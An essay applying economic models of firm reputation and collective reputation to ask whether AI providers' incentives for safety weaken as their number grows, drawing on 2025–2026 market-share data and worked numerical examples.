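# Does reputational pressure for safe AI behaviour weaken as the number of providers grows?

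## What reputational pressure is and how many providers there are

Reputational pressure is the incentive to take care because a public failure could lose a company customers, capital, staff or political goodwill. AI developers face it like any other seller. In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini generated pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour, and users spread them across social media. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, and the following Monday shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 4%.

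Google acted because of the prospect of loss, without an order from any regulator. At the time, only a handful of firms offered that kind of chatbot, and everybody knew this one was Google's. It is less clear that the same thing would happen in a market of fifty or five hundred such firms.

A provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others. A deployer builds products on someone else's model. If a bank runs its customer-service chatbot on a model from OpenAI, the bank is the deployer and OpenAI is the provider. A provider's own reputation is what outsiders believe about that firm. Its shared reputation, which economists call collective reputation, is what outsiders believe about the industry as a whole and apply to every member. Somebody who saw the Gemini pictures might have concluded that Google is careless, which hurts only Google, or that chatbots are unreliable,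 which hurts every company that makes them.

### The expected penalty

A provider deciding how much care to take has to weigh what a failure would cost it. The reputational part of that cost is a product of three terms:

expected penalty = n × a × L

Here n is the chance that anyone notices the failure, a is the chance that those who notice can trace it to its maker (attribution), and L is what the maker loses if they trace it. The terms multiply because each step depends on the one before, so the maker loses nothing from a failure that nobody notices, however angry people would have been.

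For illustration, if n is 50%, a is 80% and L is $200 million, the expected penalty for a failure is $80 million. A precaution that lowers the chance of such a failure by ten percentage points is then worth $8 million to a firm that thinks only of its reputation. If people can trace the failure only half as often, so that a is 40%, the same precaution is worth $4 million, although the failure is just as harmful and the public just as unforgiving.

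Let N be the number of providers. Whether crowding weakens the pressure depends on how n, a and L each change as N grows, and there is no reason to expect them to move together. More rivals give unhappy customers somewhere to go, which raises L, but a small firm in a crowded market has less business to lose. Journalists and researchers who can watch five firms closely may not be able to watch fifty, which would lower n. The penalty depends on the product of all three, so if doubling N raises L by half, halves a and leaves n unchanged, the penalty falls by a quarter.

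The formula leaves out what a failure does to shared reputation. It also leaves out the rush to be first to market, which can reduce care even at a firm whose own reputation is fully exposed. Usage is changing as well as N. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic on the company's marketplace, through which software developers reach hundreds of models, rose from 5.4 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Over the same year, the share from software agents, rather than from people typing, rose from 19% to 79%. So there are far more occasions for failure than a year ago, and presumably a smaller share of them are seen by a person. That would lower n even if no new provider entered the market.

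### Four providers, or eighty-five

The number of providers, N, depends on what one counts as a provider. Some developers keep their models closed, which means they keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and sell access over the internet through a programming interface, or API. Others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

Few companies sell closed models, and their number has stopped growing. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, counted four substantive providers in February. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used a looser count that included every developer whose models had ever appeared on OpenRouter. They found ten with closed models in December 2025, the same number as in April.

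Nearly all the growth has been in open-weight models. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the total number of developers rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and 75 of the 85 published their weights. This count leaves out thousands of people and small firms who post models on the sharing site Hugging Face, because few of those models are ready for a business to use through an API. Other companies develop no models and rent out computers that run other people's open-weight models. There were 27 of these hosts in November 2024 and 90 a year later, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. A person harmed by an open-weight model may therefore face a developer, a host and a deployer, all in different countries.

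The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, gives a narrower count that extends to a later date. Developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the models on offer rose from 22 to 453. The brief also reports that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some given price rose from 2 to 8 in three years. This is probably the most useful of the counts for reputational pressure, because a customer who leaves after a scandal wants a model about as good at about the same price, and most of the 47 developers cannot supply one.

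Nobody seems to have counted deployers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the closest available data, which cover how many businesses use AI at all. The finance company Ramp can observe the payments of more than 85,000 American businesses, and 55.9% of them, which should be around 47,000, paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Many of these only buy chatbot subscriptions for their staff, which does not make them deployers. But if even one in ten builds something on a model, this sample alone contains more than fifty deployers for every developer in Demirer and colleagues' count.

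### More crowded, or only longer-tailed?

Counting providers gives a firm with half the market the same weight as a firm with a dozen customers, so a count is of little use without market shares. The most recent shares for business customers come from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), which draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. Menlo is a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic, which has the largest share in the report. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026) gives the report's main figures. Anthropic took 55% of what businesses spent on models through APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI had 31%, up from 27%, and Google fell from 21% to 9%. The three together took 69% of all business spending on AI, including applications, up from 50% the year before.

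Another survey, by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, ranks OpenAI first instead. It polled 100 executives at large companies and found that OpenAI had about 56% of their spending on models, as The Decoder reported. The two surveys covered different people at different times, so neither ranking deserves much weight. In both, a few firms have nearly all of the market, and Andreessen Horowitz found that it is consolidating into an oligopoly.

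Consumer chatbot use has become somewhat less concentrated. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's estimates of web traffic to seven large chatbot sites. ChatGPT's share of visits to these sites fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 56.6% in October 2026, when Gemini had 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude had 11.7%. The list omits Meta's assistant and the big Chinese-language chatbots such as Doubao, so it somewhat overstates each site's worldwide share.

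To count firms in a way that reflects their size, economists square each firm's share, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. Four equal firms give exactly 4, while one firm with 97% and three with 1% each give about 1.06. The method gives the following results for the figures above and for Menlo's breakdown of spending on open-weight models.

| Market | Largest shares, autumn 2026 | Effective number of firms a year earlier | Effective number, autumn 2026 |
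|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on models through APIs | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Visits to seven chatbot sites | ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| US business spending on open-weight models | Kimi 61%, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11% | no figure | 2.4 |

These numbers are rough, and another measure would change them. Fortune (2026) reported data that put xAI's chatbot, Grok, at 15.2% of the mobile app market early in the year, when it had 3.5% of web visits. The app figures would give an effective number a little above three. Still, the open-weight market is about as concentrated as the closed one, despite having 75 developers. Lambert calls adoption there "brutally concentrated" because most new models are never even tried.

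So the market has gained more small providers, but customers have not spread out over dozens of firms, which is the change that would matter most here. Among business customers, the market has become more concentrated.

Two things complicate that answer. First, providers in the tail are close behind the leaders. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that a closed model on public sale had first reached its score 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. A customer who leaves a leading provider for one in the tail gives up a few months of progress, at least as benchmarks measure it. Second, the leaders change places quickly. Google lost more than half its share of business API spending in a year, and Anthropic, Google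 and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

The other complication is that models' share of use no longer tracks their share of spending. According to Menlo's figures, open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens that American businesses used in September 2026, up from 11% a year before. Their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4% over the same period, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. Failures presumably rise with use, but a developer can't lose more revenue than it has. Developers of open-weight models, who include most of the new entrants, therefore account for nearly a fifth of this use but have very little revenue to lose if their models fail.

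### Customers can leave and third parties cannot

L also depends on who gets hurt. When a model deletes a customer's files or leaks its data, the customer is harmed directly and can stop paying. Buyers seem to care about this. Willison (2024) quoted an earlier Menlo survey in which 46% of organisations that changed models gave security and safety as a reason, slightly more than named price (44%) or performance (42%). These buyers were probably more worried about their own data than about the wider public.

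Customers can also leave a provider more easily than before. Demirer and colleagues found that, among firms buying models through Microsoft's cloud service, the share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model, so they had tried an alternative without coming to depend on it.

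Even where only customers are at risk, the provider may take too little care. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider that sells to several competing deployers. Competition generally led the deployers to spend more on safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The provider could spend too little, because it could not charge for all the benefit that a safer model brought to deployers and their users. Tsoy's result on competition applies only to competition among deployers, not among providers.

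Third parties neither bought the model nor chose to use it, so they have no business to take elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that drew on more than 100 experts, treats this as a market failure. Its example is a system that lets people create fake intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

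Bengio and colleagues add that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Each of these weakens a different part of the formula:

- Diffuse harm lowers n. If a model gives slightly bad advice to a million people, no single one of them has lost enough to complain, and the pattern shows up only in statistics that somebody has to collect.
- Delay mostly lowers L. By the time the damage is plain the model may be off the market, and the managers who released it may have moved on.
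- Harm that is hard to trace lowers a. Responsibility lies with developers, application builders, deployers and users together, and outsiders rarely know enough about a firm's precautions to tell which of them was at fault.

Third-party harm can still seriously damage a provider, but only through someone who has something to withdraw, such as a business customer who finds the association embarrassing, an employee who resigns, an investor, or a legislator. The victim has to be visible and sympathetic enough for one of them to act. Having more providers does not help with that, because another provider gives a dissatisfied customer an alternative but does not give the person in the fake picture a way to escape the harm.

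## How rivals change what a single firm can lose

A customer harmed by a careless provider can leave, and L is mostly the profit the provider then loses. Since about 1980, economists have studied whether that loss grows or shrinks as rivals enter. Their work deals with products such as hamburgers, cars and legal advice, but as with AI, the buyer finds out how good the product is only after paying for it. We assume for now that outsiders blame only the firm at fault, and that its failure does not affect its rivals' reputations.

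Firms would not need reputations for safety if buyers could see how much care they took. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) sets out the standard model of that case. Buyers subtract the harm they expect from the price they are willing to pay, so every firm, even a monopolist, chooses the level of safety that is best for society. If buyers cannot observe safety and the firm does not have to compensate anyone, it spends nothing on safety, and sensible buyers expect this. AI models are much closer to the second case, because a customer can try a model on its own tasks for a week and still learn little about how hard the developer looked for rare failures.

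### The profit at risk

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court enforced them. They assumed that when a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period and none of them trusts the firm again. Even then, the threat of losing customers doesn't keep firms honest under perfect competition. The price falls to the cost of making the product properly, so an honest firm makes no profit on its future sales and loses nothing when they disappear. It can still make money once by selling a shoddy product at the full price. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for quality, so nobody makes the good product.

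To prevent this, the price has to stay far enough above cost that the future profit at risk is worth more than the one-off saving from skimping. Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money" that consumers pay. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that came out in a journal in 1983, derived how much it has to be:

price = c + r × (c − c₀)

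Here c is the cost of the careful product, c₀ is the cost of the worst product the firm could sell, and r is the interest rate over the time between purchases. If the careful product costs $10, the shoddy one costs $6 and r is 5%, the premium is 20 cents. It is that small because customers are certain to catch the firm after one period. If they notice skimping only one time in ten, r is divided by 0.1 and the premium rises to $2. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something that is hard to detect even after purchase, so safety probably needs a large premium.

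More rivals usually mean lower prices and fewer customers for each firm. Each firm then has less future profit to lose if its reputation suffers. This is the basic argument that reputational pressure weakens as the number of providers grows.

In Klein and Leffler's model and in Shapiro's, rivals can't undercut the premium that keeps a firm honest, because customers know how large it must be and take any lower price as a sign of a shoddy product. Klein and Leffler's new entrants compete instead by spending on things like logos, signs and advertising, which become worthless if customers leave. This spending uses up the profit that attracted the entrants, but it also gives each of them something to lose, and Klein and Leffler describe it as a hostage.

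Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, disputed the assumption that a low price means low quality. A firm that skimps on quality saves the difference in cost between the good product and the bad one, which is the same whatever it charges today, but it risks losing future profit. So a firm that cuts its price for one period, and keeps many of the customers it wins, has at least as much reason to maintain quality as before. Customers should believe its promise and switch. But every other firm can do the same, and the price premium that gave them all a reason to maintain quality can't survive.

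The result needs two conditions. The price cut must raise the firm's market share enough, now and later, to pay for itself. It also must not make that share more erratic, because a firm with unusually many customers is tempted to cheat them and leave the market. When both conditions hold, and firms do not punish each other for cutting prices, no equilibrium exists in which firms reliably make the good product. Two firms are enough for this to happen. The problem in Kranton's model is price competition, and the number of firms matters only by making that competition fiercer.

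Kranton suggests that medieval guilds dealt with the problem by both policing quality and restricting competition. German pewterers' guilds banned too much lead, which a buyer would discover only after long use. Guilds also forbade work after nightfall and limited how many apprentices a shop could take on.

The modern evidence that Kranton reviews is thin but points the same way. A 1990 study by Nancy Rose found that more profitable American airlines were safer. The correlation was strongest for small carriers and particularly clear in incident data from 1981 to 1986, after deregulation. However, a well-run airline may be both safer and more profitable for reasons unrelated to reputation. A study by John Kwoka found that advertising lowered both the price and the quality of optometrists' services.

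### Somewhere else to go

All of this assumes that customers leave a firm they catch skimping. With only one seller, they may have nowhere else to go, and the opposing argument starts from that possibility.

*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) begins with a puzzle about monopolists that goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. Suppose a monopolist always works hard. Its product still sometimes fails through bad luck, but after a long run of good results customers become convinced that the firm is conscientious and blame every later failure on luck. Failures then no longer harm the monopolist, so it has no reason to keep working hard, which contradicts the assumption that it always does.

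Competition changes this because customers judge a firm against its rivals. In Hörner's model, some firms never work hard, while others will if it is profitable. Customers see only their own results, each firm's prices and whether it has kept its customers. They can switch for free. In the equilibrium Hörner focuses on, a customer leaves after a single bad result because there are always firms with a spotless record to go to. This threat is enough to make every firm capable of working hard do so, even though there are so many firms that none has a noticeable share of the market. If this is right, reputational pressure need not weaken as the number of providers grows.

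The discipline in Hörner's model also drives careful firms out of business. If careful work succeeds 95% of the time in each period, only about 36% of careful firms are still operating after twenty periods. Hörner notes other equilibria, in which customers forgive a bad result in return for a lower price.

Hörner and Kranton disagree mainly about what customers infer from a price cut. In Kranton's model, customers infer nothing about care. In Hörner's equilibrium, prices are already so low that any firm cutting further would no longer find hard work worthwhile. Customers know this and avoid such a firm, so rivals cannot compete the premium away, and firms with long clean records keep charging more.

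Two studies give some support to Hörner's side. Sandford, in *Competition and Endogenous Impatience in Credence-Good Markets*, modelled services such as doctor visits, where customers try a firm for a while before deciding whether to stay with it. The more alternatives customers had, the fewer bad outcomes they tolerated, and the harder firms worked. A laboratory experiment, *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, compared monopolies with markets of four sellers and let buyers see each seller's past record. When sellers could set their own prices, the four-seller markets had low prices and high quality, while the monopolies had high prices and low quality. This is evidence that four sellers are better than one, but the experiment did not test larger markets.

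### A worked example

Both arguments can be right in the same market, for different numbers of firms. Suppose N identical firms each decide how much to sell, and the total sold determines the price. In the simplest textbook version, each firm sells q = 60/(N+1) units at a margin of q per unit, so its profit is q² per period.

Skimping on care saves 8 per unit, or 8q in total. Customers detect it with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a profit of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today, so a profit of 1 in every future period is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. A firm that loses all its future profit therefore loses 9q². In the terms used earlier, L is 9q² and n × a is 0.1, so the expected penalty is 0.9q². Care pays when this is at least 8q, or equivalently when

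0.9q ≥ 8

This holds for up to five firms. With six, each firm sells about 8.6 units, and skimping is worth the risk.

Now suppose detection costs the firm only a share (N−1)/N of its future profit. This would happen if disappointed customers picked a new supplier at random from all N firms, including the one they had just left. A monopolist would then lose nothing, a firm with one rival would lose half, and a firm with nine rivals would lose 90%.

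| Number of firms | Units sold by each | Saving from skimping | Expected penalty if all future profit goes | Expected penalty if (N−1)/N of it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 240 | 810 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 160 | 360 | 180 |
| 3 | 15 | 120 | 202.5 | 135 |
| 4 | 12 | 96 | 129.6 | 97.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 72 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 55.1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 24.1 |

In the last column, care is profitable when there are two, three or four firms, but not when there is one or when there are five or more. The second firm makes a big difference because it gives customers an alternative. The tenth adds almost nothing to their options but still reduces every firm's margin.

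Among other simplifications, the example assumes that a firm skimps for one period and then goes back to being careful. This makes no difference if a firm that is caught loses all future profit, since a firm that skimps until it is caught faces the same threshold. The assumption that output is fixed matters more. A firm with lower costs would want to sell more, and if each extra unit lowers the market price by 1, the gain from skimping rises from 8q to 8q + 16. Being careful is then profitable with up to four firms if detection costs a firm all future profit, but only with exactly two if it costs the smaller share. The thresholds are therefore sensitive to the assumptions, and because the numbers are invented, they can't be used to estimate how many AI providers are too many. The rise and fall in the second case is the part worth taking seriously, because more rigorous models also produce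 it.

### Models in which the effect goes both ways

Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, compares what a firm saves in the short term by skimping with how much more it earns with a good reputation than with a bad one. Competition reduces the saving and the earnings under either reputation. If it hurts a disgraced firm more than a trusted one, the difference in earnings grows and the firm has more reason to take care. If competition is fierce enough, even a trusted firm earns almost nothing, and the reason to take care disappears.

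In one of Bar-Isaac's numerical examples, a firm can credibly promise high quality when it has between 3 and 23 rivals, but not when it has fewer or more. With one or two rivals, the firm would still do decent business after losing its reputation. The example requires some tuning of the parameters. The low-quality product is only about 4% worse than the high-quality one on the model's scale, and the firm values next period's profit at about half of this period's. The example shows that this pattern is possible, but not that it is common.

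The example also assumes that the rivals always make the good product. When Bar-Isaac let every firm choose, more competition never made the condition that guarantees care easier to meet, unless firms had some additional reason to be careful. One such reason is that a failure would hurt sales of a firm's other products. With that included, more competition could again make the condition easier or harder to meet, and the direction of the effect could change more than once. Google clearly has other products to protect. At the time of the Gemini pictures, most of Alphabet's value was in its search and advertising business, and new chatbot developers do little to reduce what such a diversified firm could lose.

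Dana and Fong (2011), in *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, also find that quality can peak at an intermediate number of firms, but for a different reason. A few large sellers can often keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects that a price cut would start a price war. If skimping on quality would also end this tacit collusion, a firm that skimps loses the high prices as well as its reputation. Dana and Fong show that high quality can then survive among a few firms even where both a monopolist and a competitive industry would certainly produce low quality. This is awkward for anyone who wants AI to be both cheap and safe, since high prices are part of what keeps the firms careful.

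*Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) separates two common meanings of "more competition", which are more similar products and more firms. In its model, reputation and partial legal liability together give firms a reason to spend on safety. When products become more alike, prices fall, and a firm gains less by protecting its reputation. Adding competitors also reduces that gain, but it changes how much a firm saves by cutting safety as well. In an earlier version (Chen and Hua, 2015), that saving shrinks too, so the net effect is unclear. In the published version, the saving can rise or fall. For AI, the similarity of models is probably worth watching at least as closely as the number of developers.

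### Are large firms more trustworthy?

A crowded market has more small firms in it. Eric Rasmusen and Edward Iacobucci have both argued that, contrary to a common assumption, these firms have as much reason to be careful as large ones. A firm with twice the sales has twice the future profit at risk, but it also saves twice as much by skimping, so the two effects cancel out. In the worked example, the condition 0.9q ≥ 8 applies to the margin per unit, which happens to equal q, so a firm that doubled its sales at the same margin would be no more careful. Rasmusen (2016) allows an exception for monopolists, who find it easier to keep quality up when they sell more than one product.

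Klerman, in *Reputational Economies of Scale*, replies that the cancelling depends on customers always detecting low quality. Usually they don't, and a firm that sells more gives them more chances. If each shoddy unit has a probability ρ of exposing the firm, then the chance that at least one of q units does so is

s = 1 − (1 − ρ)^q

and the lowest price at which the firm stays honest is (r + s)/s times the cost of the careful product, if the shoddy one costs nothing to make. Take an interest rate of 10% and a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure per unit. A firm selling 100 units then has to charge 2.05 times its cost before customers can trust it. One selling 1,000 units has to charge 1.16 times its cost, and one selling 10,000 needs only 1.10. Large firms can therefore undercut small ones and still be honest, and Klerman concludes that they would drive the small ones out. Klein and Leffler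 had noticed something similar in a footnote: friends who compare notes are more likely to have bought from the same firm if the firm is large.

Klerman seems to have the better argument for AI. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will fairly quickly embarrass the provider of a chatbot that has a billion conversations a month, but may never come to light in one that has a few thousand. In the worked example, if the chance of detection were proportional to a firm's sales, and 10% for a firm selling 20 units, taking care would be profitable with up to three firms rather than five.

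Another, simpler reason to doubt the cancelling is that the cost of care in AI often does not grow with sales. A developer pays for most tests of a new model for dangerous behaviour only once, whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Skimping therefore saves a large firm roughly as much as a small one, but the large firm has far more future profit at risk. If skimping saved every firm in the example a fixed 160 per period, the amount it saves each firm in the table when there are two, care would again be profitable with up to three firms.

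A large firm may still be careless if its customers cannot leave, because it is then in the position of Hörner's monopolist. Klerman's formula does not cover this case, since it assumes that customers desert any firm they catch being careless.

### Which assumptions fit AI

In Hörner's model, customers face no switching costs. Business customers of AI models come fairly close to this, but most firms in Demirer and colleagues' data that had tried several models still relied mainly on one.

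In Kranton's model, this kind of stickiness makes a firm's market share steadier, which lowers the premium needed to keep the firm honest. But it also means that customers won with a low price tend to stay, which makes a price war more attractive. The second effect looks stronger in a young market, where many customers have not yet settled on a supplier, although nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI.

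The premium survives price competition only if customers distrust low prices, and buyers of AI seem to have little reason to. Open-weight models are far cheaper than closed ones, and much of that gap must come from factors other than care, such as smaller models and hosts that never paid for the training. A low price is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, which favours Kranton's argument over Hörner's.

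Price pressure varies widely across the market. Where more than twenty hosts rent out the same open-weight model, their products are nearly identical, which is Chen and Hua's bad case. A host can still choose how much care to take, such as whether to filter dangerous requests, but it probably has little margin to pay for that care. The leading closed models differ more from each other, and three firms take nearly all of what businesses spend on models through APIs. That part of the market looks more like the few-firm case, where Dana and Fong, and Bar-Isaac in some examples, find the strongest incentive to take care.

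Klein and Leffler's hostage, an investment that loses its value when customers leave, fits AI developers less well than their large, unrecoverable spending on training suggests. A data centre keeps its value because its owner can rent it to someone else. The trained model does lose value, but it would have lost most of it within a year or so anyway as better models came out, so there may be little left to lose by the time a slow-moving scandal breaks. A developer that has published its weights has already given the model away.

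**Selling at a loss.** Many AI developers lose money, but they may still expect large future profits, which are what matter in all these models. Klein and Leffler point out that a growing firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest than one whose sales are flat, because it has more future business relative to what it could gain by cheating today. If profits in the worked example grew by 5% every period, care would be profitable with up to eleven firms instead of five, provided a firm that is caught loses everything. A scandal can also scare off the investors an unprofitable company depends on, which would hurt it sooner than losing customers.

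The same reasoning is much less reassuring for firms that do not expect to last. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium can keep it honest, because in its last period it has no future sales to protect. Customers who foresee this stop paying for quality in the period before, then in the one before that, and so on back to the first. If the closing date is uncertain, trust does not collapse completely, but the incentive to be honest is still weaker. If each firm in the worked example has a 10% chance of closing every period for reasons unrelated to its conduct, care is profitable for at most two firms.

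The providers to worry about are probably the many small ones, a lot of which must suspect that they will not survive the next few years. New entrants add to their number even when the market leaders remain few, profitable and careful.

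## When blame falls on the whole industry

Outsiders sometimes blame a whole industry for one firm's failure, whereas in the models so far they blame only the firm at fault. *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which was one company's doing but damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry.

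When people blame the whole industry for a careless firm's failure, that firm bears only part of the reputational damage it does, and careful firms suffer for failures they did not cause. Every firm also benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it helps to earn it, so each is tempted to free-ride. That temptation should grow with the number of firms, and in most models it does. The exceptions depend on which firms share the reputation and on whether a scandal harms each firm less when there are more firms.

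### How newcomers inherit a bad name

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, working paper 1993, journal version 1996) was probably the first formal model of shared reputation. In the model, outsiders see only part of what each member of a group has done, so they fill the gaps with what they know about the group. A member's prospects therefore depend partly on what other members did, including some who have since left. If outsiders saw everything, they would judge each member on its own record, and if they saw nothing, members would have no reason to behave well.

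Tirole's main application is corruption, but the reasoning carries over to care. In each period an agent meets a new client, who offers either a valuable job that requires trust or a lesser job that doesn't. Some agents never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when it pays. In a group that clients trust, opportunists stay honest if

G < δ × x × (B − b)

Here G is what an agent gains in each period by cheating, x is the chance that a client finds out about past cheating, and B − b is how much more the valuable job pays than the lesser one. The discount factor, δ, also allows for the chance that the agent leaves the group. If G is 10, x is 20%, B − b is 100 and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 18, which is more than G, so the agent does better by staying honest.

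The group can also be thoroughly corrupt with the same numbers. Clients offer everyone the lesser job if they expect opportunists to cheat and enough of the group are opportunists or cheats. A clean record then earns nothing, so opportunists do cheat, as clients expected.

A single lapse can move a group from the good state to the bad one. Suppose cheating becomes so tempting for one period that everybody does it. These agents' cheating may now come to light later, and they carry on cheating. Clients cannot tell innocent newcomers from old offenders who were never caught. With the numbers above, a newcomer who expects clients to distrust everybody for the next eleven periods does better by cheating from the start. That adds another offender to the group, so clients never regain their trust, even after everyone involved in the original lapse has gone. A one-period crackdown can fail because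 trust takes longer than that to return.

This result probably overstates the danger for AI, because it requires that clients not know how long a member has been around. People usually know when a prominent AI developer started, and they may give a new one the benefit of the doubt. Tirole also presents the lasting damage from a short lapse as an example and doesn't prove that reputations generally fall faster than they recover. The effect of distrust on incentives does seem to apply to AI. If the public already thinks that all AI companies are reckless, a new company gains little by being careful.

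Tirole also explains how some groups avoid the problem. Car buyers don't know who assembled their car and judge it by the manufacturer's name, but the manufacturer can fire workers who do a bad job. AI developers can't remove each other from the industry. An industry association could expel a careless member, but that member could go on selling AI.

### A stock that every firm can draw on

Tirole's model does not cover the effect of group size. Winfree and McCluskey (2005) made that their main question in *Collective Reputation and Quality*. They treat an industry's reputation like a fish stock that several fleets share. A firm reduces the stock when it sells poor products at the price that good ones have earned, and adds to it when its products are better than buyers expect.

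In the model, N identical firms each sell one unit per period, and no firm enters or leaves. Buyers cannot trace a product to its maker, so every firm gets the same price, which rises with the shared reputation, R. Over time, reputation moves towards the average quality of what the industry sells:

change in R = v × (average quality − R)

where v is the speed at which buyers learn. Each firm pays the full cost of its own quality, q, but makes up only 1/N of the average. Winfree and McCluskey find that in the long run

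p′(R) = (1 + rN/v) × c′(q)

The left-hand side is how much the price rises with a little more reputation. On the right, c′(q) is the cost of a little more quality and r is the interest rate. As N grows, the term in brackets grows, so firms stop improving their products even when further improvement would cost much less than it would earn the industry. Slow learning makes this worse, because a firm can sell poor products for longer before the price falls.

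Suppose the price rises one for one with reputation, quality costs q²/2, r is 5% and v is 1. By this equation, ten firms each choose 70% of the quality that a single firm would, and fifty firms each choose 30%.

The true decline could be much steeper, because one step in the derivation is doubtful. Winfree and McCluskey assume, in effect, that when reputation rises by one unit every rival raises its quality by one unit, which makes each firm's own effort go further. They infer this from the fact that quality equals reputation in the long run. But that is true only at the point where the industry settles, and it does not determine how firms respond to a change. In the illustration, rivals have no reason to respond at all, since extra quality is worth the same to them whatever the current reputation. The condition then becomes

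p′(R) = N × (1 + r/v) × c′(q)

and ten firms choose only 10% of the single firm's quality, while fifty choose 2%. Quality falls as N rises in both versions, so the direction of the result looks safe, but its size does not.

Winfree and McCluskey had Washington apples in mind. The "Washington Apple" sticker shows where an apple grew but not how it tastes. Growers in the state could make money by selling the previous year's apples, which lose their crispness in storage, as fresh fruit. The industry as a whole wanted this to stop and persuaded the state legislature to ban most such sales after 1 October. A packing house sued, and in 2002 a judge ruled in its favour.

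In principle, firms could discipline each other without a law. Each could threaten to neglect quality for a while if the industry's reputation ever dropped, and the threat might keep everyone careful. Winfree and McCluskey doubt that this would work with as many firms as there are apple growers, for the same reason that large cartels tend to collapse. The threat has a further drawback in AI, because a firm might carry it out and release more unsafe models.

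In the model in *Collective Reputation and Market Structure* (Fleckinger, 2007), firms choose both the quantity and the quality of what they sell. Buyers know the average quality on the market but not that of any one product. As firms enter, quality falls and total quantity rises. If each unit of quality θ costs θ²/2 to make, two firms together sell 1.8 times as much as a monopolist would, at 30% of the quality. Four firms sell 2.3 times as much as the monopolist, at about 8% of the quality.

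At first, buyers lose from the extra competition because quality falls by more than the lower price makes up for. Once quality reaches the legal minimum, it can't fall further, so each new firm makes buyers better off. Fleckinger concludes that either a monopoly or perfect competition is best for society, depending on how high that minimum is. But that conclusion covers only the interests of buyers and sellers. Third parties who suffer when a product fails are worse off with more competition, because there are more products and each is less safe.

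### How many firms before care stops?

The role of attribution is easiest to see in a simpler example. Suppose a precaution costs a firm 3 and cuts the chance of an incident by 0.1. An incident costs the industry 100, which all N firms share equally, and the firm that caused it may also suffer a loss of its own. The firm takes care if

0.1 × (own loss + 100/N) ≥ 3

The precaution is always worthwhile for the industry as a whole, since it saves at least 10 and costs 3. The table gives the left-hand side, which is the precaution's value to the firm that pays for it.

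| Number of firms | Each firm's share of the industry's loss | Value of care with no own loss | Value with an own loss of 10 | Value with an own loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

If firms bear only the shared loss, they stop taking care when the fourth firm enters. If each firm also bears a loss of 10 of its own, they stop when the sixth enters. If that individual loss is 30, they keep taking care however many firms enter, because it covers the cost of the precaution by itself.

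A firm's own loss from an incident depends on how often people can trace the incident to it. Suppose the firm would lose 60 if they did. If people can trace half of incidents, its average own loss is 30, and it takes care however many rivals it has. If they can trace only a quarter, the average is 15, and the firm stops taking care once there are seven firms. So the number of providers matters a lot when incidents are hard to trace and may not matter at all when they are easy to trace.

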